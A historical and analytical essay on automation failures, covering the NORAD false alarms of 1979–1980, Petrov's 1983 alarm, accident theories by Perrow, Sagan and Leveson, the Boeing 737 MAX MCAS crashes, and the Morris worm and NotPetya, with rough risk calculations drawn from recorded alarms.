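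Five weeks later, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The immediate cause was that data from a test scenario had entered the computers handling live warnings, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The same false attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon because the system automatically forwarded such warnings.

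The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says the false warning data came from software that engineers were using to test the computers, and that they could not explain why it reached the live display. It calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

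At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) adds that bomber crews went to their planes. Defence Secretary Harold Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had access to the military's records, but he also had a reason to reassure Carter.

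According to Brown's report to Carter, forwarded up the chain in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within 60 seconds that their direct data did not match NORAD's display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown reported that a threat assessment conference firmly concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real.

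According to a later National Security Archive summary of declassified documents, however, it took NORAD eight minutes after its screens had shown 1,400 missiles to conclude that an attack was under way. The State Department's *Soviets and the False Missile Alert* (1979) supports Brown's six minutes, but it adds little independent evidence because it was a briefing for allies whose confidence Washington wanted to keep. The sensors clearly contradicted the display from early on, but it is less certain how quickly everybody at NORAD accepted this.

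### A faulty chip, May and June 1980

The errors of 1980 began in a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

The chip could hold four binary digits, and changing one of them can turn a zero into a two. It did not analyse radar data or estimate the chance of war. But the receiving computers treated its output as a count of Soviet missiles. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake, because their display received its data by another route and nothing in their command post showed what they were sending out.

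The first alarm, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles and the reserve command centre's showed 9,000, but nobody ordered an alert. The next alarm came in the early hours of 3 June and lasted half an hour. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the June alarm from several official accounts that do not fully agree.

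| Time (Eastern) | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later 200. |
| 2:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. |
| 2:29 | SAC's display clears and the crews shut down the engines but stay aboard. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
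| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference. Soon afterwards a display shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed. |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later. |

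Officers had several reasons to doubt the displays. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the displays differed between command posts.

To find the fault, NORAD then ran the computers in the same configuration again. Engineers had added a program to catch the error, but it missed the error on 6 June, when SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. For the second time, SAC sent its crews to start their engines. Within minutes, NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC stayed on alert until 17 minutes after the first false reading. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers held no threat assessment conference for this alarm, although GAO later counted one.

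In the most famous story from these years, told by the future defence secretary Robert Gates, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour and the figure of 2,200, which contains only twos and zeros, both fit the June alarm. But Gates was retelling another man's memory, so the date remains uncertain.

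### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

The Soviet alarm came just after midnight, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people aboard. Few official documents about the alarm are public. Most of the story comes from Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at a warning centre south of Moscow, who described the night to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999.

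The centre received data from a new satellite system called Oko. Its satellites scanned the American missile fields for the heat of missile engines. They viewed the fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of bright clouds. That night the Sun, the satellite and the missile fields were in an unusual alignment, and the sensors registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as engine heat. The computer reported one launch, which it rated as highly reliable, and then four more.

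Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first, because a missile from the United States would not rise above their horizon until well into its flight. Petrov later said he had been far from certain.

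He therefore had less to go on than the American officers, whose independent sensors contradicted the false displays within a minute or so. His judgement depended partly on an assumption about American strategy. The same reasoning would have misled him if clouds had produced a hundred false launches, or if the United States had planned to open a war with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. Even if he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to believe the warning, and Podvig argues from Khromov's notes that Soviet leaders may have intended to wait for explosions before retaliating.

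### Perrow and Sagan on accidents in complex systems

Engineers could predict how the chip and the satellite sensor would behave, but not how the far more complicated warning systems around them would. GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's system alone. The engineers did not know that test data could reach the live display, that a bad chip would turn a line check into an attack warning, or that clouds could look like missiles from a particular orbit.

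The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He classified systems by their interactions and their coupling. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is *tightly coupled* if its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that trouble spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a few well-understood ways. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, because there is usually time to correct a mistake in one department before it spreads.

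Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have accidents in which small failures combine unexpectedly. He called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from how the system is built. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. Engineers added NORAD's line check, for example, to make communications more reliable, but it supplied the stream of zeros that the faulty chip corrupted.

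The alarms also showed tight coupling. SAC's duty officer could send crews to their aircraft without waiting for a conference, because bombers still on the ground when missiles arrived would be lost. Hart and Goldwater say that on 3 June the Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The threat assessment conference had started the take-off procedure, and nobody stopped it in time.

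Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared it with high reliability theory, which researchers had developed by studying organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to this second theory, people can operate dangerous technology safely for long periods if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The record of nuclear weapons seemed to strongly support it, since there had never been an accidental nuclear war.

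Sagan found many more close calls than this record suggested. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. No explosion followed. In 1979, test data again caused a false warning of attack at NORAD.

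Sagan also explained why organisations might not learn enough from such events. Officials have reasons to protect their reputations and budgets, so they tend to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual and leave the design alone. The events of 1979 offer some support for this. Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, and its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm they paid for a separate test centre, which GAO priced at $16 million.

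Brown had assured Carter in November 1979 that new rules for test computers ruled out a repeat. He was right about that error, but a different machine produced the next false warning. In 1985 GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

One weakness of Perrow's theory as a guide to nuclear risk is that it predicts an accident eventually but not how soon, so a long safe record never refutes it. A close call can also support either theory. Sagan saw a system that nearly failed, while his opponents could point out that the last barriers held. Which reading is more convincing depends largely on how close the alarms came to causing a launch.

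### The case that the safeguards worked

Those responsible for the system did not think the false alarms had nearly caused a nuclear war. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to one. They said the machines had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented anything irreversible. They regarded starting the bombers' engines as a sensible precaution, because sending the aircraft to attack would have required many further steps controlled by senior leaders.

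Brown took a similar view in public but was more worried in private. In the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum of 7 June, he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested how to answer questions from the public. He accepted that automated warnings would sometimes be wrong, but he was confident that human safeguards would catch all false alerts. He wrote that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions" would follow from ambiguous computer information. He added that starting a few engines was much milder than keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air, as SAC had done in the 1950s and 1960s.

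The evidence supports the weaker part of this assurance. Officers doubted the displays almost immediately, at least in June 1980, and the president never had to decide anything. Wright thinks low tension helped in November 1979, but officers also recognised the error in June 1980, when the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and relations were poor. "No chance" was still much too strong, because none of these alarms came during a direct military confrontation, when people would have been more ready to believe them. Sagan adds that a false alarm might coincide with a real Soviet missile test, which satellites and radars would also detect.

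American precautions might also have looked threatening from Moscow. Journalists asked a defence official whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert could raise their own in response. He would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Podvig agrees that people must stay in the loop, but he concludes from the June alarms that their presence guarantees little. On 3 June, the officers had direct data showing that no attack was under way, and NORAD had repeatedly told them so, yet they still called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explained the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds much too generous. SAC's second alert, on 6 June, is even harder to defend, because by then everyone knew that the system was producing false messages.

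In Podvig's view, the officers' procedures assumed that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, which affected both the checklists and what seemed like sound judgement. He imagines replacing the numbers on the display with an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. An officer who telephoned NORAD to query it might get no useful answer, because the people there might not know how the program had reached its conclusion. The officer might then show *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Podvig nevertheless thinks that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it probably matter more than the sophistication of the technology. This is close to the view that what a machine is connected to matters more than how intelligent it is.

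Human judgement deserves only limited credit for 1979 and 1980, because the decisive evidence came from comparing the warnings with independent sensors, which showed nothing, and a simple program could have done that. After June 1980, NORAD added software to check that outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews. People were most valuable when nobody had written the right rule in advance, because they could notice that something made no sense, as when the Pentagon's display showed that 220 missiles had already landed in the United States, though nothing had exploded there.

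Scepticism about warnings is also risky. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts, which had seemed confused even after deciding the data was wrong, could have handled a genuine attack that began with false data. A warning system that never raised a false alarm would probably miss some real launches, so designers have to accept some errors of both kinds.

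### A calculation from recorded alarms

Hart and Goldwater's figures make it possible to apply the yearly-chance expression, which multiplies the occasions per year, the chance of a wrong trigger and the chance that nothing stops it. They cover the 18 months from January 1979 to June 1980:

- 3,703 routine missile display conferences
- 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America (78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980)
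- 4 threat assessment conferences
- 0 missile attack conferences

If the 147 possible threats are counted as the occasions, there were 98 a year. A machine that launched missiles whenever the evidence was strong enough for officers to call a threat assessment conference would have a 4/147 chance, or about 2.7 percent, of a wrong trigger on each occasion. If no person could intervene, the last factor would be 1, and the expected number of wrong launches would be 98 × 4/147 × 1, or about 2.7 a year. This number is above 1, so it can't be a probability. The exact formula gives a 93 percent chance of at least one wrong launch in a year.

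The records do not show how often people would fail to stop a wrong launch. All four threat assessment conferences ended safely, but even if people failed half the time, four safe endings in a row would happen about once in 16 times. The table therefore uses several values for the chance of failure.

| Chance that people fail to stop a wrong launch | Chance of a wrong launch in one year | Chance over fifty years |
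|---|---|---|
| 1 (no human decision point) | 93% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 2.6% | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.27% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.027% | 1.3% |

Even officers who are wrong only once in 1,000 times leave a risk of about one in eight over half a century.

The calculation assumes that 18 months in which NORAD was having unusual trouble with its computers were typical. It also assumes that the alarms were independent, although the faulty chip caused several in a row, and that people are as likely to fail in calm times as in a crisis. The row without a human decision point makes the machine look safer than it was, because officers had already dismissed 143 of the 147 possible threats before the other four reached a threat assessment conference.

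In other ways the machine is too crude. One of the four conferences was prompted by the rocket body of October 1979, which only one radar had reported. Another was prompted by a real Soviet exercise in March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, explains that the possible course of one missile in that exercise covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A machine that waited for satellites and radars to agree on a large attack would not have launched on any of the four. That is encouraging, but 18 months without a false launch is still compatible, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, with a rate of up to two a year, so nobody could responsibly connect such a machine to nuclear weapons on that evidence.

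Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler made a much more careful estimate in 2013, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*. They defined inadvertent war as one that begins when a country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is retaliation. They combined fault trees with a statistical model of events that occur at random times, and estimated how often crises and false alarms happen and how likely leaders are to launch in response. They included both countries and used ranges instead of single numbers. They also considered two cases separately, one in which a false alarm could cause war at any time and one in which it could do so only during a crisis.

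Their estimates of the yearly chance ran from well below 0.1 percent to about 7 percent. In the simpler calculation above, 7 percent a year would require people to fail at about 1 in 37 threat assessment conferences, though this comparison is rough because that calculation ignores Russian alarms. Records show how often the machines were wrong, but both approaches have to rely on judgement for the chance that a president or general secretary would have launched. No leader of either country is known to have faced a false warning that had survived every earlier check.

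## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control software

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which followed a simple rule and could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The pilots had to undo what it did, whereas in the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, people had to act on the wrong information before anyone could be harmed. False readings triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had greatly expanded MCAS's authority without making it more intelligent, so its history comes close to a controlled comparison.

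### The rule and its enlargement

In 2011 Boeing needed to compete quickly with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing 737. The 1960s airframe sat low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, engine thrust at a high angle raised the nose further. In a tight high-speed turn that regulators require as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back.

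Small metal vanes on the wings did not solve the problem, so Boeing turned to software. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a small adjustable wing at the tail that tilts the nose up or down. In simplified form, its rule was

push the nose down = flaps up and autopilot off and measured angle of attack above a set level

The original design also required a high g-force, the extra weight felt in a tight turn, to activate, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled badly near low-speed stalls. Such stalls do not involve a high g-force, so Boeing dropped that condition. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has less effect in slower air. Boeing's managers approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified.

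The stabilizer could move just under five degrees in the nose-down direction. If the software moved it 0.6 degrees at a time, it would reach that limit after about eight uncorrected activations, but at 2.5 degrees it would take only two. When Indonesian investigators later tested two activations in a simulator with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move.

MCAS could activate repeatedly because of how the software reset. Pilots could counter it with thumb switches that moved the stabilizer back, but if the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again. FAA (2021) listed this reset and the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. The MAX had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

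The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from ten aviation authorities and NASA, described MCAS as evolving from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". The comparison is imperfect because the milder version never carried passengers and Boeing changed the trigger as well as the limit. But the redesign did not make the software any better at recognising a stall.

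### The two flights

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the spare cockpit seat, recognised what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

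The next morning the aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots never used the switches. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. A diver died while searching for the victims. Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that they listed nine contributing factors.

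Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with no known technical faults. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), the left angle-of-attack sensor began giving wrong readings shortly after takeoff. It soon read about 75 degrees, while the right sensor read about 15. The wrong readings set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and it continued until near the end of the flight.

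MCAS activated four times. This crew did cut the power to the stabilizer motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer back by hand. They appear to have restored the power so that the motor could move it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

Investigators still disagree about whether the Ethiopian pilots were partly at fault. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes how American and French authorities criticised Ethiopia's final report for blaming only Boeing. The American agency, the NTSB, concluded that the left sensor's vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird, and pointed out that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. The French agency, the BEA (2023), accepted that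 MCAS had contributed to the crash but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first activated.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Aircraft designers rate each possible failure by its likely consequences. The American regulator defines a *catastrophic* failure as one expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and advises that no single broken part should cause one. Boeing gave a false activation of MCAS a lower rating, so its hazard assessment did not require a second sensor.

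The lower rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that a false activation would look to them like a *runaway stabilizer*, a fault they train for, in which the motor drives the stabilizer toward its limit. Under official guidance, pilots could be expected to recognise this fault and respond within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance on reaction times.

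When a bad sensor falsely activated MCAS, the failure was much more confusing than an ordinary runaway stabilizer. MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently instead of continuously, and the same false reading set off the stick shaker and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how these combined warnings would affect pilots. An alert meant to warn the crew that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft, because the software had wrongly tied it to an optional display.

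Boeing already had evidence against the four-second assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, a trained test pilot took more than ten seconds to stop a runaway stabilizer and judged the result catastrophic. Another pilot stopped it in about four seconds with help from a colleague. An engineer asked at the time whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating on the assumption that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". The slow response appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the regulator. The test predated the redesign and involved a stabilizer that kept moving until the pilot stopped it, so it did not exactly reproduce either version of MCAS.

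Most airline pilots also did not know MCAS existed. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual, writing that it operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA agreed. The committee's staff could not establish whether he knew about the redesign. But cost had influenced Boeing's approach for years. In 2013, employees recorded that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact", and one of the programme's main goals was to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. Boeing maintains that it repeatedly told regulators and airlines about MCAS.

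These facts make it hard to call the pilots an effective human check on MCAS. They had the formal power to stop it, and one crew did so with a third pilot's help, but the other crews had little information and very little time.

In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that an unrepaired MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Even this estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. There are three known flights on which a false reading activated MCAS, and two of them crashed. If crews really failed only once in 100 times, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be

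3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. This is a crude test, because the FAA's assumption applied to crews who had received new instructions after the first crash, and only the Ethiopian crew had. There may also have been flights on which pilots dealt with the problem and nobody recorded it. Even so, 99 in 100 was probably far too optimistic.

### Whether the crashes were predictable

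The MAX is a difficult case for the view that simple tools are safe because people can predict them. The software followed its rule correctly on both flights, and anyone who knew the rule could have predicted what it would do with a false reading. To predict how the whole system would behave, someone also had to consider how a bad sensor, repeated commands, several alarms and uninformed pilots would combine.

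Several Boeing engineers came close to identifying the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to adjust the stabilizer, engineers discussed repeated activation. One wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning the stabilizer would end up far out of position. He did not think this was a safety problem. Another, asked about faulty sensor data, wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Participants in a meeting that month decided that no redesign was needed, and Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated activations no worse than a single one.

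MCAS followed a rule simple enough to understand, but people at Boeing who were responsible for it were mistaken about what it would do. The chief project engineer later told the House committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he had not known that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

A theory of accidents by the engineer Nancy Leveson, set out most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), helps explain this. Safety engineers have traditionally treated an accident as a chain of failures, which they try to prevent by making parts more reliable and adding backups. Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties, because parts that all meet their specifications can still interact dangerously.

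One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Investigators think that sensors in its legs registered a jolt as the legs unfolded, and that the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software did what its programmers had written it to do, so neither had failed in the ordinary sense.

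Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, either a person or a machine, acts on a process according to a *process model*, its representation of the process's current state. Feedback keeps the model up to date. Accidents happen when the controller's actions violate a *safety constraint*, a condition the system must always meet, often because the process model no longer matches reality. MCAS and the pilots were controlling the same stabilizer, and both had wrong process models. MCAS's model was little more than one sensor reading, and the pilots' model left out MCAS.

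Her theory extends to managers and regulators, who also control a process from limited information. Boeing did not update some of the certification documents to describe the enlarged version of MCAS, so parts of the FAA had outdated information about what they were approving. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification process examined individual changes well but did not require analyzing how they all interacted across the whole aircraft. In its letter to the FAA, the review warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

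Each MAX crash began with a faulty or broken sensor, so neither is a pure example of an accident without component failure. Only the software's role fits that description. But broken sensors are ordinary in aviation, and Leveson's theory helps explain why one could bring down an airliner. Leveson is more optimistic than Perrow, who thought some accidents inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. She thinks engineers can prevent many of them by identifying the right safety constraints and designing the system to enforce them. On the MAX, one such constraint would have been that no single false reading may move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

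Simple tools can reasonably be defended on the grounds that both crashes resulted from negligence. The engineers had asked the right questions, and a few hours in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the resulting alarms might have revealed the danger. The sunlight that triggered false alarms from Soviet satellites in 1983 was much harder to anticipate. But simplicity protects people only if they use it to find such dangers, and this one reached passengers even though Boeing had experienced engineers and an outside regulator.

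### Diagnosis and repair

The software's simplicity made the fault easy to find once people looked for it. Boeing warned airlines about false angle-of-attack readings eight days after the Lion Air crash, and four days later it described MCAS to them. The flight recorder had stored the sensor readings and the stabilizer's movements, and a short rule connected the two, so investigators did not have to guess why the software had moved the stabilizer.

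According to Boeing, the repaired MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training and a working alert for sensor disagreement.

Boeing had used similar safeguards before. An earlier version of MCAS, on the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker, had much less authority than the one on the MAX.

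| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX when it crashed | 737 MAX after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | Once | Repeated | Once |
| Size of each movement | Limited, so pilots could counter it more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees | Limited to what the control column can override |
| What pilots had to do | Pull back on the column | Cut power to the stabilizer | Pull back on the column |

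None of these safeguards made MCAS much more intelligent. Comparing two readings is about as simple as comparing one reading with a set level. The other changes reduced what the software could do and gave authority back to the pilots. Boeing created the danger by giving MCAS more authority and removed most of the danger by limiting that authority. This is good evidence that, for a tool of this kind, what it controls matters more than how intelligent it is.

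Engineers could also test the repair thoroughly, because two sensors that can each be right or wrong give only four combinations. The dangerous one is now the case in which both are wrong in the same way. To use invented figures, if each sensor gave a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would do so on one flight in 10 billion. Real failures are not always independent. In 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 froze in similar positions during a test flight near Perpignan, France, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft crashed, killing all seven people aboard. This is why the other limits on MCAS matter. Even if both sensors on a MAX gave the same false reading, the software should move the stabilizer only once, and by an amount the pilots can counter.

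Boeing said that the changes would prevent the flight conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again. This is a strong claim from a company with an obvious interest in making it, but investigators have not blamed MCAS for any crash since the aircraft returned to service. If the controller had learned its behaviour from data, engineers could not have repaired it in the same way, because they would have had no short rule to correct and too many possible inputs to test one by one.

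Boeing and the FAA knew the cause of the first crash within two weeks, but that did not prevent the second. They relied on instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian flight crashed four months later. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again for another 20 months.

### Why the harm was far from existential

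Each copy of MCAS controlled one stabilizer on one aircraft. About 387 MAX aircraft were in service when regulators grounded them. If every one had crashed with 189 people aboard, about 73,000 people would have died, or roughly one in every 110,000 people alive. That would have required hundreds of sensors to fail at once, because a false reading on one aircraft did not affect the others. Everyone else could still investigate the crashes, ground the fleet and change the software, so MCAS could not have caused a permanent loss of humanity's future.

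## The Morris worm and NotPetya

Each copy of MCAS stayed on the aircraft where Boeing had installed it. A *worm* is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, so its reach can grow long after its author releases it. Unlike a worm, a *virus*, as Spafford defines it in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. The Morris worm of November 1988 and NotPetya of June 2017 both followed fixed rules, yet they reached thousands of computers without the owners' permission. Their spread is therefore a test of whether only an intelligent system can gain connections that nobody gave it.

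### The Morris worm's reinfection rule

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University when he released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and government laboratories. The worm got into computers through flaws in common software, weak passwords, and arrangements that let users move between machines without a password. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor the network's security was. A Cornell commission was less sure of his motive, partly because he declined to speak to it. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, quotes its suggestion that the worm was perhaps just "the unfocused intellectual meandering of a hacker".

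Morris apparently did not mean to crash anything. Several copies on one computer would slow it down and attract attention, so the worm checked for an existing copy and normally moved on if it found one. But he feared that administrators would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he programmed the worm to install another every seventh time a computer reported having one. He also expected routine shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear away accumulated copies. The court found that he had underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer.

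An invented example shows how much this mattered. Suppose the worm has already reached every computer on a network, so that every check gets a yes and one in seven adds a copy. If each copy makes c checks in a given period, then after t periods

average copies per computer = (1 + c/7)ᵗ

If each copy makes one check a day, a computer has about 2.5 copies after a week, and its users probably won't notice anything before the next shutdown. Under the same rule, if each copy makes seven checks an hour, the number doubles every hour and passes 1,000 in ten hours. A real computer would slow down under the load, which would also slow the copying, but by then nobody could use it for anything else.

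eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* calls the one-in-seven ratio a fatal design flaw, but a more cautious ratio might only have delayed the trouble. At one in seventy, the copies in the faster case would grow by 10 percent an hour and pass 1,000 in about three days, still well before a weekly shutdown. Morris had written the program and knew its rule exactly, so he had excellent component predictability. His mistake was about how thousands of copies would behave together.

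Morris soon realised the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The Cornell commission found that he had made only "minimal efforts" to stop the worm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, but GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) traces it to an estimate that 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. Somebody then applied that percentage to the whole internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000, while Spafford gives 3,000 to 6,000.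 The worm therefore probably infected between 2 and 10 percent of the internet.

The Harvard researcher also estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end looks too low, because two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500 to GAO, mostly in staff time. The worm destroyed no files, but computer experts told GAO that a slightly different program could have erased them, or altered them without anyone noticing for weeks.

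### NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine

NotPetya was designed to destroy data. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, but victims who paid did not get their files back. Its makers released it on 27 June 2017, the eve of a Ukrainian public holiday, through accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

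NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) attributes this to flaws in its design. It also spread through the links between international companies' Ukrainian offices and their networks elsewhere. It hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, which suggests that NotPetya's makers did not control where it went, though they may not have cared. Within hours it had reached hospitals in Pennsylvania and a chocolate factory in Tasmania, according to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (WIRED, 2018), as quoted by Boing Boing.

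Published estimates of the losses at the best-known victims are as follows.

| Company | Business | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx, mainly its subsidiary TNT Express | Parcel delivery | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $250 million to $300 million |
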